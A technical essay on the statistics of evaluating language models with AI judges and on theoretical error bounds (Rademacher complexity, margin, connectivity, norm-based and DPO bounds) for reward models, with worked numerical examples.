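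The 95% margin is 9.3 points, wider than the 6.8 points from averaging the 200 human labels, because dividing by 0.56 magnifies the errors in q₀, q₁ and p. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can give a narrower margin than the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge scores. The threshold is higher when most answers are acceptable or most are unacceptable.

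In general, the condition in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* amounts to a squared correlation (ρ²) above one half. Together with Dorner and colleagues' theorem, this means that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can't make this correction more precise than human labels alone. Weighted PPI is more precise than the correction with the same random labels, because its variance is about ρ² times the correction's when judge scores are plentiful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also derives conditions under which PPI-style estimators have strictly lower variance than this kind of correction.

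The sensitivity and specificity method was tested with seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. None of the judges was accurate enough to beat human-only evaluation, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction can also disturb a ranking that was already right. In 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data, with human labels on 10% of the comparisons for the correction, GPT-4.1's uncorrected verdicts put six models in the right order 86 times, and its corrected verdicts only 46 times. Gemini 3 Flash's uncorrected verdicts never gave the right order, and its corrected verdicts did so 37 times.

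The sensitivity and specificity correction has an advantage over PPI when the developer reuses old labels on a new policy. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and people labelled a set in which half the answers were acceptable. The judge approves 60% of that set, 10 points too many. If 80% of the new policy's answers are acceptable, the judge approves 78% of them. PPI with the old labels subtracts 10 points and gives 68%, while the correction gives the right figure of 80%. The correction works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new answers. They may change if the new policy writes longer answers and the judge tends to approve longer ones.

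### Simulations with small labelled sets

These results mostly describe large samples. Ian Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tests PPI on small ones and packages the methods in the Python library evalstats. The main simulation compares groups of outputs that people would rate equally, so any significant difference is a false positive. It covers nine common statistical tests in 2,046 scenarios each, with 200 runs per scenario. The scenarios vary the judge's bias and noise, the number of outputs, the number of human labels and the type of score. At a 5% significance level, the PPI-corrected tests gave false positives about 5% of the time, while tests on raw judge scores often gave many more.

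High agreement with people did not prevent this. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was greatest when agreement (measured, for example, by the intraclass correlation) was between 0.80 and 0.90. The risk returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement lowered the risk, but a judge with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time in one setting.

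A statistical test is more likely to pick up a judge's systematic bias when the judge's verdicts have little random noise. Suppose people would accept 60% of the answers from each of two policies, but the judge's approval rate is 3 percentage points higher for the policy that writes longer answers. With 5,000 answers from each policy, a test on the judge's verdicts would give a significant difference about 86% of the time. Scoring more answers makes this false finding more likely.

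Arawjo demonstrates the problem on 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). Six language models scored the same essays, and their average agreed with the raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial". Yet a test on the raw model scores found a difference between the topics (p = 0.00019). Correcting the scores with PPI, using 30 human-labelled essays per topic, gave p = 0.31. When the choice of labelled essays was randomly repeated 300 times, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

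Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. Arawjo also advises a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge scores and human labels, at which the judge makes each label worth about one and a half. The label minimums are meant to keep the statistics valid and don't guarantee a useful estimate. With 30 labels, 300 judge scores and a squared correlation of 0.4, the labels are worth about 47, and the margin around a 60% acceptance rate is still 14 points. If the judge matches all 30 labels, the correction treats it as perfect, although 30 matches rule out only error rates above 9.5%.

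### When people don't label a random sample

Every correction in the simulations relies on labelling a random sample of answers. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are short and half are long, and the judge overestimates by 2 points on short answers and 20 on long ones, an average of 11. If people label only short answers because they are quicker to read, the developer subtracts 2 points instead of 11 and reports 68% instead of 59%. Labelling more short answers would narrow the interval but leave the estimate 9 points too high.

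Unequal sampling is harmless if the developer knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the answer by the inverse of that chance, as in the doubly robust estimator. Weighting cannot correct a sample in which long answers had no chance of selection. In Arawjo's simulations, the corrected tests performed worse when labelling was not random. Tests that compare conditions on the same items, such as the paired t-test, were least affected by mild departures from random labelling. These tests require people to label each selected item under every condition.

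Tuning the judge on the labelled answers causes a similar failure, even if the sample was random. Tuning reduces the judge's error more on those answers than on others, so the correction is too small. The developer can avoid this by tuning on separate labels, as with a final test set.

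## Bounding error from the training comparisons with Rademacher complexity

All the methods so far need labels that were not used to build the evaluator. A developer who has used every label for training can still bound the population error from the training error, but this requires far more data.

Such a bound has to hold for every function that training could have picked. The union bound covers k candidates listed in advance, but a reward model has real-valued weights, so k is infinite and the union bound gives no useful bound. Yet two reward models whose weights differ only in the sixth decimal place choose the same response in almost every pair, so counting them separately is wasteful. Rademacher complexity avoids counting functions by measuring how much their outputs on the sample can vary.

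### Matching random signs

Take a sample of n comparisons, z₁ to zₙ, and a class F of functions that each assign a number to a comparison. Give every comparison a random sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each draw of the signs, find the function whose outputs match them best, and then average over all draws:

Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(zᵢ) ].

This is the *empirical* Rademacher complexity, because it depends on the particular sample.

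Suppose there are three comparisons, each between a response A and a response B, and A is longer in all three. A function outputs +1 if it picks A and −1 if it picks B. If the class contains only the rule "pick the longer response", its outputs are always (+1, +1, +1), and (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3 averages zero over the random signs. The class has no other function to choose when the signs change, so its complexity is 0.

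Adding the rule "pick the shorter response" gives a class of two rules, the better of which matches the signs to the extent |s₁ + s₂ + s₃|/3. This is 1 for the two sign patterns where all three signs agree and 1/3 for the other six, so the complexity is (2 × 1 + 6 × 1/3)/8 = 1/2. Adding a third rule that picks A, A and B, together with its opposite, raises the complexity to 2/3. A class that can produce all eight patterns of choices matches any signs perfectly and has a complexity of 1. The training error of such a class gives no information about its population error, because the class can fit any labels.

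By Massart's lemma, the complexity of a class of k functions with outputs of ±1 is at most √(2·ln(k)/n), which contains the same ln(k) as the union bound. An infinite class produces only finitely many patterns of choices on n comparisons, so k can be the number of patterns instead of the number of functions.

A bound based on counting patterns still requires many comparisons for a reward model. Llama-3.1-8B represents a text by 4,096 numbers, and a linear function of those numbers can usually produce every possible pattern of choices on 4,096 comparisons. Under the standard limit on how fast the number of patterns grows beyond 4,096 comparisons, bounding the gap at 5 points with δ = 5% requires about 33 million comparisons. Limiting the size of the weights greatly reduces this number.

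### The proof, and where it needs independence

The main theorem appears with a full proof in *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, a chapter of the textbook by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2012), *Foundations of Machine Learning*. Let G be a class of losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every g in G satisfies

population average of g ≤ training average of g + 2·Rad(G) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

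The proof has five steps.

1. Let Φ be the largest gap between population average and training average over the whole class. Replacing one comparison changes a training average by at most 1/n, so it changes Φ by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to quantities other than averages, then shows that Φ exceeds its own expected value by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ/2. This step needs independent comparisons.
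2. Imagine a second sample of n comparisons, which nobody has to collect. The population average of g equals the expected average of g on this second sample. The expected value of Φ is therefore no larger than the expected value of the largest difference between the two samples' averages. The second sample has to come from the same distribution as the first, independently of it.
3. Toss a coin for each i and, on tails, swap the i-th comparisons of the two samples. A swap reverses the sign of the i-th term in the difference. If all 2n comparisons are i.i.d., the swapped samples are exactly as probable as the original ones, so putting a random sign in front of each term leaves the expectation unchanged. This step relies most directly on independence. If ten training comparisons share a prompt, swapping one of them produces a sample that the real sampling procedure would hardly ever produce.
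4. Split the difference into one sum for each sample. Each sum contributes at most the Rademacher complexity averaged over samples, which explains the factor of 2. This step needs no further assumption.
5. Replace the average complexity with the complexity on the actual sample. This takes McDiarmid's inequality again, and so independence again. The deviation from this step counts twice and the one from step 1 counts once, which gives the factor of 3.

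When comparisons share prompts, the usual repair is to swap whole groups at a time, which makes the effective n smaller.

The theorem concerns losses, but a reward model outputs scores. By the *contraction lemma*, if a loss changes by at most L when the score difference changes by 1, the complexity of the losses is at most L times the complexity of the score differences. The lemma holds on any fixed sample, so it doesn't require independent comparisons.

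### A linear reward head on frozen features

A reward model's choice between responses y and y′ depends only on r(x, y) − r(x, y′), so we measure the Rademacher complexity of the class of score differences. The simplest realistic case is a *linear head*. The developer uses a language model with fixed weights to compute a feature vector φ(x, y) for each response, and trains only a weight vector w, so that r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). Let zᵢ now stand for the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. The score difference is then w·zᵢ, and the head is right when this is positive.

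Suppose that w has length at most W and every zᵢ has length at most B. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of Σ sᵢzᵢ and has the full length W, so

Rad = (W/n) · E‖Σ sᵢzᵢ‖.

An average length is never more than the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the square gives a term ‖zᵢ‖² for each comparison and a term sᵢsⱼ(zᵢ·zⱼ) for each pair of different comparisons. The signs are independent of each other and average zero, so the second kind of term disappears. What remains is at most nB², and therefore

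Rad ≤ (W/n) · √n · B = WB/√n.

The number of features doesn't appear in the bound, so a head with 4,096 weights has the same bound as one with a million if W and B are the same.

For two comparisons whose vectors z₁ and z₂ have length 1, the complexity depends on the angle between the vectors. If they are at right angles, s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ always has length √2, so the complexity is W/√2, or about 0.71W. If they point the same way, the sum has length 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the complexity is 0.5W. The head is less able to fit random labels when the outputs in every comparison differ in the same respect.

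### The margin bound

The contraction lemma doesn't apply directly to the error rate, because an error count jumps from 0 to 1 as the score difference passes zero, so no finite L works. The remedy is a ramp. Choose a margin γ above zero, and let the loss be 1 for score differences of zero or less, fall in a straight line to 0 at γ, and stay there. The ramp has a slope of 1/γ, and it is never below the error count. It is also never above the *margin error*, which counts a comparison as wrong unless the preferred response wins by at least γ. Combining the pieces gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

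population error ≤ training margin error + 2WB/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

If WB/γ = 10 and δ = 5%, the last two terms add up to (20 + 4.07)/√n, and keeping them within 5 points takes about 232,000 comparisons. A held-out test with the same tolerance and failure probability takes 738, and it bounds the population error from both above and below, while the margin bound limits it only from above. For an upper limit alone, 600 held-out comparisons are enough.

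The ratio WB/γ has no units, since doubling every weight doubles both the scores and the margins. It has a large effect on the result.

| WB/γ | Comparisons for a gap of 5 points | Gap with 60,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79,000 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 232,000 | 9.8 points |
| 20 | 777,000 | 18.0 points |
| 50 | 4.3 million | 42.5 points |

A developer can't simply choose a low ratio. At a ratio of 1, the margin equals the largest score difference the head could produce, so almost every comparison counts as a margin error. At a ratio of 10, a comparison with a feature difference of full length B avoids a margin error only if the cosine of the angle between that difference and the weights is at least 0.1. This requires much stronger alignment than chance would produce, since two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

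Suppose the reward model in the running example is a linear head with a ratio of 10, a training error of 10% and a training margin error of 15%. The 60,000 training comparisons then give an upper limit of 24.8% on its population error. The 1,000 held-out comparisons, with 200 errors, give an upper limit of 23.9% by Hoeffding's inequality.

Some of the excess comes from the form of the theorem. WB/√n bounds the complexity on every sample, so the developer can skip step 5 of the proof, which reduces the number of comparisons needed from 232,000 to about 180,000. If the root-mean-square length of the feature differences is half the maximum, the complexity halves too, and the original version of the bound needs 79,000 comparisons. A sharper calculation of the complexity can reduce the number little further, because WB/√n is the exact value when the feature differences are at right angles to each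 other and all have length B. The bound requires so many comparisons mainly because it covers every head with weights up to length W, including heads that training would never produce.

The bound also requires the developer to fix W and γ before seeing the comparisons. Trying twenty margins and reporting the best result requires a union bound over the twenty, which raises the number of comparisons needed from 232,000 to about 260,000. The developer also has to freeze the features. If the developer fine-tunes the language model on the same comparisons, the class includes every feature map that fine-tuning could reach, and the bound has to include norms for all the layers.

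### Score margins and connectivity

The margin bound applies to any yes-or-no classifier with scores. In preference data, comparisons also link responses to one another, and some sets of links determine the scores better than others. Pukdee and colleagues study how this affects accuracy. They assume every response has a true score and ask how often the learned scores put two test responses in the same order as the true ones.

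A learned score difference has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true difference, so larger errors are harmless for pairs whose true scores are far apart. The size of the errors depends on the Rademacher complexity of the score differences, divided by what the paper calls *connectivity*. For any two score functions in the class, with difference h, we can divide the average of (h(y) − h(y′))² over the training comparisons by the variance of h over the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio. It is low if two score functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree about the test responses.

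With three responses A, B and C to one prompt, and a class that allows any scores, the connectivity is 3 if the data compares all three pairs equally often. If the data compares only A with B and B with C, the worst case is an h with values 1, 0 and −1 on A, B and C. The average squared difference is then 1 and the variance is 2/3, so the connectivity falls to 1.5. If the data never includes C, two score functions that differ only on C fit the comparisons equally well, so the connectivity is 0.

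The resulting guarantee holds for every threshold k above zero:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose true scores differ by at least k) − D·C/(k² × connectivity).

Here C contains the Rademacher complexity and a confidence term, and D is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. For a linear head, C shrinks as 1/√n, so doubling the connectivity lowers the last term as much as quadrupling the data would.

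This formula should not be used for numerical estimates, because C includes the reciprocal of the logistic function's slope at the largest possible score difference. This factor is about 9.5 if scores lie between −1 and 1, and about 22,000 if they lie between −5 and 5. Score differences of 9 and 10 correspond to preference probabilities of 99.988% and 99.995%, which take a huge number of labels to tell apart.

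Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with 16 items and known true scores. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, made learning more accurate, especially with few comparisons. Low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the true scores were far enough apart.

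They also trained four linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. They tested all four on the same prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training data | Score margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
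| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that strongly emphasise safety have large margins but low connectivity to the test data, and their heads were the least accurate. SHP has the highest connectivity and the smallest margins, and its head was the second most accurate. These results roughly fit the theory, except that PKU-SafeRLHF's head was no less accurate than HH-RLHF's, despite having about a quarter of the connectivity and slightly smaller margins. With only four datasets, many other explanations would fit equally well, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test data. The table also reports the margins of the learned scores, while the theorem concerns the true margins. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the test data, so the accuracies measure agreement with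 that model and not with people.

For these heads, the margin bound would guarantee little at this scale. With 10,000 comparisons and WB/γ = 10, it adds 24 percentage points to the training margin error. Even a head with zero training margin error would be guaranteed only 76% accuracy, and only on the kind of data it was trained on.

### Deep reward models without a fixed form

A linear head can express only some reward functions. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume only that the true reward is a smooth function of d input numbers, and they let the network grow with the number of comparisons, N. They bound the *regret*, which is the average true reward lost by taking the response that the learned model ranks first instead of the best one. Leaving out constants and a term for the failure probability, the regret is at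 most of the order of

( N^(−β/(d + 2β)) )^(1/(3 − 2α)).

The smoothness β is roughly the number of times the true reward can be differentiated. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how clear human preferences are. If α is close to 1, there are very few prompts on which people are nearly evenly split between the best response and another one.

With d = 100 and β = 2, the inner exponent is −2/104, or −1/52. Halving the inner term therefore takes 2⁵² (about 4.5 × 10¹⁵) times as many comparisons, whereas halving the complexity of a linear head takes four times as many. The inner term falls only from 1 for a single comparison to 0.81 at N = 60,000. Clear preferences make a large difference to the regret, but the rate is still very slow. Halving the bound on the regret takes about 2⁵² times the data when α is close to 1, compared with 2¹⁵⁶ times when α is 0.

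The rate is slow because a function known only to be smooth can behave differently in every region of its input space, so the data has to cover all of them. Even splitting each of 100 coordinates in half gives about 10³⁰ regions. Real reward functions probably depend on far fewer directions, and a model that finds those directions could learn much faster than the bound suggests.

The simulations in the paper use d = 10, where halving the inner term takes 2⁷ = 128 times the data. Luo and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on 16,384 comparisons. As the networks grew, regret first fell, because larger networks could represent the true reward better, and then rose, because they fitted the noise. Many sizes in between did almost equally well. In a second experiment, the researchers made preferences nearly even in 10 to 80% of the comparisons, and regret rose with that share.

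The theorem also assumes a finite set of possible responses, with enough comparisons to link all of them. For a table of items, this coverage condition amounts to connectivity. Assuming a finite set is reasonable when choosing among a few actions, but a language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, and the bound grows with the square root of the number of possible responses.

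### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that response and a reference model's, and DPO fits these scores with the Bradley–Terry loss. The trained policy is therefore also a learned evaluator, which ranks higher the response whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) bound the accuracy of these choices in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They add that high accuracy doesn't guarantee better writing, since training can make both responses in a pair less probable while moving their ratio in the right direction.

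Their bound says how far the policy's loss can lie above the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. It adds up four terms:

- an approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows;
- 1/24 of a quantity called the *triangle-curl*;
- eight times the Rademacher complexity of the scores;
- a confidence term, 2M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where M depends on the range of the scores.

The triangle-curl measures how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits. For three responses A, B and C, consider the sum of the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Under Bradley–Terry, this sum is zero because the scores cancel. The triangle-curl is the average square of the sum over random triples. Wills and colleagues prove that if the triangle-curl is above zero and preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, some excess loss remains for a network of any size whose scores have a fixed limit.

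This excess need not make the evaluator less accurate. Suppose all responses have a clear ranking, and people favour the higher of any two by two to one. Bradley–Terry would require odds of four to one between the first and third of any three responses, so the model is wrong. The sum for each triple is ln 2 or −ln 2, and the triangle-curl is 0.48. A score that follows the ranking still makes the best possible choice in every pair and agrees with 66.7% of labels. But the theorem bounds the lost accuracy by the square root of twice the excess loss, so the triangle-curl term alone allows a drop of 20 percentage points. The guaranteed accuracy is then 46.7%, which is worse than guessing, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

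The square root also increases the number of comparisons needed. With scores between −1 and 1, the confidence term alone would require about 21 million comparisons to guarantee an accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best possible, even if the Bradley–Terry model held exactly and both the approximation error and the Rademacher complexity were zero. Halving that tolerance would require 16 times as many comparisons.

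### Uses other than certification

These theorems compare a model with an ideal that nobody can observe, such as the true scores, the smoothness of the true reward or the exact preference probabilities, so a developer can't fill in the numbers. Where the example values above allow a calculation, the result is usually too large to be useful. The formulas still show what makes an evaluator better or worse, and some of that can guide decisions about data.

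Connectivity is the most practical case because its formula depends on the responses in each pair but not on which one people preferred, so a developer with frozen features can compute it before paying for any labels. A candidate set of unlabelled pairs with very low connectivity to the intended use is a poor choice, although the synthetic experiments show that high connectivity does not guarantee a good one. Pukdee and colleagues say that how to improve connectivity in practice remains an open question.

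The triangle-curl distinguishes between two reasons why a model's loss might stop improving. If people's preferences don't fit any set of scores, neither a larger network nor more comparisons will remove the excess loss, and the developer needs a model that can represent such preferences. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from data to future work.

A similar bound helps in deciding whether to add machine-made labels. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models for simulated robots from 100 labelled pairs of movements, where an earlier method used 2,000. The reward model then labelled additional generated pairs, and *LEASE* kept only those on which the model was confident and several copies of it agreed. In the paper's bound, the extra pairs count towards n, but they also add a term equal to the share of machine labels that are wrong times the largest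 possible loss. With δ at 5%, going from 100 pairs to 10,100 lowers the confidence term from 0.41 to 0.04. If 10% of the machine labels are wrong and the loss is at most 1, the new term adds 0.1 however many pairs there are, so filtering out wrong labels soon matters more than generating further pairs. The bound treats the generated pairs as independent draws from the same distribution as the human-labelled ones. But a learned simulator produced them and the reward model selected them, so the bound is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for estimating the error.

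To bound the error itself, a developer with 232,000 labelled comparisons can set aside 738 at random before training. This guarantees an estimate within 5 percentage points in either direction without any assumption about norms, margins or true scores, and leaves 99.7% of the labels for training.

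## Bounds for norm-bounded networks and what has replaced them

The complexity of a linear head depends on the length of its weight vector, not the number of weights. Researchers have looked for a similar result for whole networks, because fine-tuning a language model into a reward model changes many weight matrices. Their bounds use a limit on the size of each matrix. The bounds multiply these limits across layers, and for trained networks the product is usually so large that the bound on the error exceeds 100%. More recent bounds depend on how short a description of the trained model can be, and a few are low enough to be informative.

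### Two measures of a weight matrix

A neural network of depth d has d weight matrices. It multiplies its input by the first matrix, applies a simple function to each number in the result, and passes the output to the next matrix. The function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) multiplies the first number of an input by 3 and the second by 4. Its *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, √(9 + 16) = 5. Its *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which it can lengthen an input, which is 4. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) expresses both norms through the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along perpendicular directions (here 3 and 4). The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and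 the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

The spectral and Frobenius norms of a matrix are equal if it has rank one, meaning only one singular value is above zero. Otherwise they can differ widely. For example, the identity matrix with 4,096 rows has a spectral norm of 1, because it leaves every input unchanged, but a Frobenius norm of 64.

### From 2^d to √d

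Suppose that every input has length at most B and that the Frobenius norm of layer j is at most Mⱼ. Write M for the product of these limits over all d layers. In 2015, Neyshabur and co-authors proved that the Rademacher complexity on n examples is at most of the order of

2^d · B · M / √n.

For a linear head the bound is WB/√n, so M plays the part of the weight length W. The factor 2^d is new, and the proof shows where it comes from. The proof removes one layer at a time, which researchers call *peeling*:

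1. The last layer outputs a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. As with a linear head, the weights that best match the random signs give M_d times the length of Σ sᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is the vector that reaches the last layer for example i.
2. Each aᵢ is the ReLU of the previous layer's output. The contraction lemma removes the ReLU, but for lengths of vectors this costs a factor of 2.
3. The remaining problem is the same one for a network with one layer fewer. Repeating the argument down to the input multiplies the norms and the factors of 2, and leaves the average length of Σ sᵢxᵢ, which is at most B√n.

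According to Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, the factor of 2 in the contraction step is generally unavoidable. They keep it but put it where it does less harm. For any random quantity X and any positive λ,

E[X] ≤ (1/λ) · ln E[e^(λX)].

They peel the layers inside the exponential. Each layer still doubles the average, but the average now sits inside a logarithm, so d layers add ln(2^d)/λ = d·ln(2)/λ instead of multiplying the result by 2^d. A large λ makes this term small, but another term grows in proportion to λ. At the best compromise the two together are proportional to √d, and the theorem is

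complexity ≤ B · M · (√(2·ln(2)·d) + 1) / √n.

At depth 10 the bracket equals 4.72. The table shows how many examples reduce the complexity to 0.05 when B is 1. The unstated constant in the 2015 bound is assumed here to be 1.

| Bound | Every norm is 1 | Every norm is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and co-authors | 419 million | 440 trillion |
| Golowich and colleagues | 8,900 | 9.4 billion |

Doubling each of ten norms multiplies M by 1,024 and the number of examples required by 1,024², or about a million. With a margin of 1, a complexity of 0.05 adds 10 percentage points, not 5, to the margin bound for a classifier. It adds up to 20 for a reward model, because every score difference combines two outputs of the network.

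The figure of 8,900 assumes norms of 1, and a network with norms that small can hardly compute anything. If each of the first nine matrices has two equal singular values and a Frobenius norm of 1, each singular value is 0.71. The nine layers together then shrink the input to at most 4.4% of its length, so no score can reach a margin of 1. Raising the nine norms to √2 removes the shrinkage but increases the number of examples to 4.6 million.

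### Bounds with spectral norms

Bartlett and co-authors replaced most of the Frobenius norms with spectral norms in 2017. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound is

B · (product of the spectral norms) · ( Σ (ρⱼ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) / √n,

where ρⱼ is the sum of the lengths of layer j's rows, divided by its spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), ρ is 7/4. As Golowich and colleagues point out, ρ is never below 1, so the sum contributes at least d^(3/2), which is 32 at depth 10.

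This is worse than 4.72 when every matrix has rank one, but much better when the matrices have many large singular values. Consider a network of depth 10 whose first nine matrices are identity matrices with 4,096 rows, followed by a weight vector of length 1. If the inputs contain no negative numbers, the first nine layers leave them unchanged and the network is a linear head. The table gives the number of examples needed for a complexity of 0.05, again omitting unstated constants and logarithms.

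| Bound | Examples |
|---|---|
| Linear head | 400 |
| Bartlett and co-authors | 5 × 10¹² |
| Golowich and colleagues | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| Neyshabur and co-authors | 1 × 10⁴¹ |

Almost all of the networks that these bounds cover are more complicated than this one.

### Removing the depth

Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on depth or width. If the product of the Frobenius norms is limited and the network's output is not negligible, at least one matrix must be close to rank one. Replacing it with an exactly rank-one matrix barely changes the output. That layer then passes on a single number, so the later layers compute a function of one variable, which has low complexity. However, the bound shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4), apart from logarithms, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, whereas halving a 1/√n bound takes four times as many.

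*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) keeps the faster rate. It applies the exponential argument to successive groups of layers and uses the spectral norms to control the intermediate results. For each depth k from 0 to d − 1, let R(k) be the product of the first k spectral norms divided by the product of the first k Frobenius norms, with R(0) = 1. The new bound replaces the bracket √(2·ln(2)·d) + 1 with 15·√(ΣR(k)). The ratios usually fall quickly, so the sum hardly depends on depth unless nearly all the early matrices are close to rank one.

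This result settles a question about very deep networks but does not tighten the bound at ordinary depths. The sum is at least 1, so Sellke's factor is at least 15, while the older bracket stays below 15 up to a depth of 141. Both bounds also contain M, which usually affects their size far more.

### Why the product of norms remains

An example shows that M can't be removed in general. Suppose every hidden layer has one neuron and all ten norms are 2. The network can then compute 1,024 · max(0, u·x) for any vector u of length 1. If the inputs have length 1 and point in many different directions, the complexity of these functions alone is about 1,024/√(2n). Reducing that to 0.05 takes about 210 million examples, and no other method of proof can lower that number.

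Golowich and colleagues prove a general lower bound of order BM/√n when the Frobenius norms are limited. When only the spectral norms are limited, the lower bound is larger by a factor of the square root of the width, so no bound based only on spectral norms can be independent of the network's size. For networks with more than one layer, their construction uses an activation function that acts on a whole vector at once, unlike the ReLU. The lower bounds hold for some data and some networks in the class, so more information about the data or the training could still give a better guarantee.

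### Transformers and fine-tuning

These theorems don't cover language models, which are transformers, because a transformer's attention layers multiply activations by each other rather than applying a fixed matrix followed by a simple function. In 2022, Edelman, Goel and co-authors proved a bound for norm-limited transformers that grows only logarithmically with text length. Trauger and Tewari removed the dependence on text length in 2023. Both bounds still depend on the norms of the weight matrices.

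Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only a little, so a bound could limit the change in each matrix instead of the whole matrix. This works for a linear head, because the complexity depends on how far the weights can move and not on where they start. Magen and Shamir show that it can fail for a matrix W followed by a fixed *Lipschitz* function, meaning one whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. If W starts at a non-zero matrix and may move a limited Frobenius distance from it, no guarantee holds independently of the dimensions of W, even when the starting matrix has a very small spectral norm.

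Such a guarantee exists if the starting matrix is zero, but the number of examples it needs is exponential in the square of (norm limit ÷ tolerance). With a norm limit of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, that square is 400. Up to constants and logarithms, a linear head would need on the order of 400 examples, while the matrix could need a number exponential in 400.

These results are for the worst-case Lipschitz function. But for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation applied to each neuron, Magen and Shamir prove a bound that depends on the weights' distance from a non-zero initialization and not on the size of the network. No comparable bound is available for a fine-tuned reward model with dozens of attention layers.

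### Norm bounds on trained networks

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) computes a recent norm-based bound for two trained image classifiers. The first recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. Its test error was 0.50%, and the bound on its error was 314 million percent. The second, a ResNet18, sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. Its test error was 5.84%, and the bound was 3.8 × 10²¹ percent.

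One reason is that large networks can fit even random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and the networks fitted those labels almost perfectly. The class of functions such a network can represent therefore has close to the maximum complexity on this data, so a bound that covers the whole class is useless. A norm-based bound can do better only if networks that fit real labels have much smaller norms, relative to their margins, than networks that fit random ones.

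Training does little to keep norms small. Bazinet and colleagues attribute their result to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards larger weights. The Bradley–Terry loss also rewards them. If a reward model scores the preferred output 2 points above the other, doubling its scores lowers the loss on that pair from 0.13 to 0.02. A uniform increase in scale would cancel out in a margin bound.

The norms can also grow relative to the margins. Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), trained networks on larger and larger sets of digits, stopping each time at the same margin. The test error fell, but the norms grew so much that the bounds rose. A bound proportional to M/√n stops improving if M grows as √n. In a network of depth 10, an increase of only 26% in each layer's norm cancels the benefit of a hundred times as much data.

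Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a classification problem on which gradient descent finds accurate classifiers but uniform convergence fails. For almost every training set, there is another equally probable one on which the trained classifier gets nearly every example wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to allow for these other sets, so it is close to 100% even if it covers only the classifiers that gradient descent would produce.

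Norm-based measures may be unreliable even for ranking networks, which does not require a tight bound. In 2020, Jiang, Neyshabur and co-authors trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures that might predict the generalisation gap. Bazinet and colleagues cite this work for the finding that norm-based measures sometimes correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who chose between reward models by their norms could therefore do worse than by choosing at random.

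### What the bounds might explain

Researchers who prove norm-based bounds rarely offer them as certificates. Golowich and colleagues call their assumption that the product of the norms is limited "quite restrictive in practice" and say they want to show that at least some limits on norms make network size irrelevant. Sellke adds that bounds based on weight size fit common practice, since developers often use weight decay, which penalises large weights, or stop training early.

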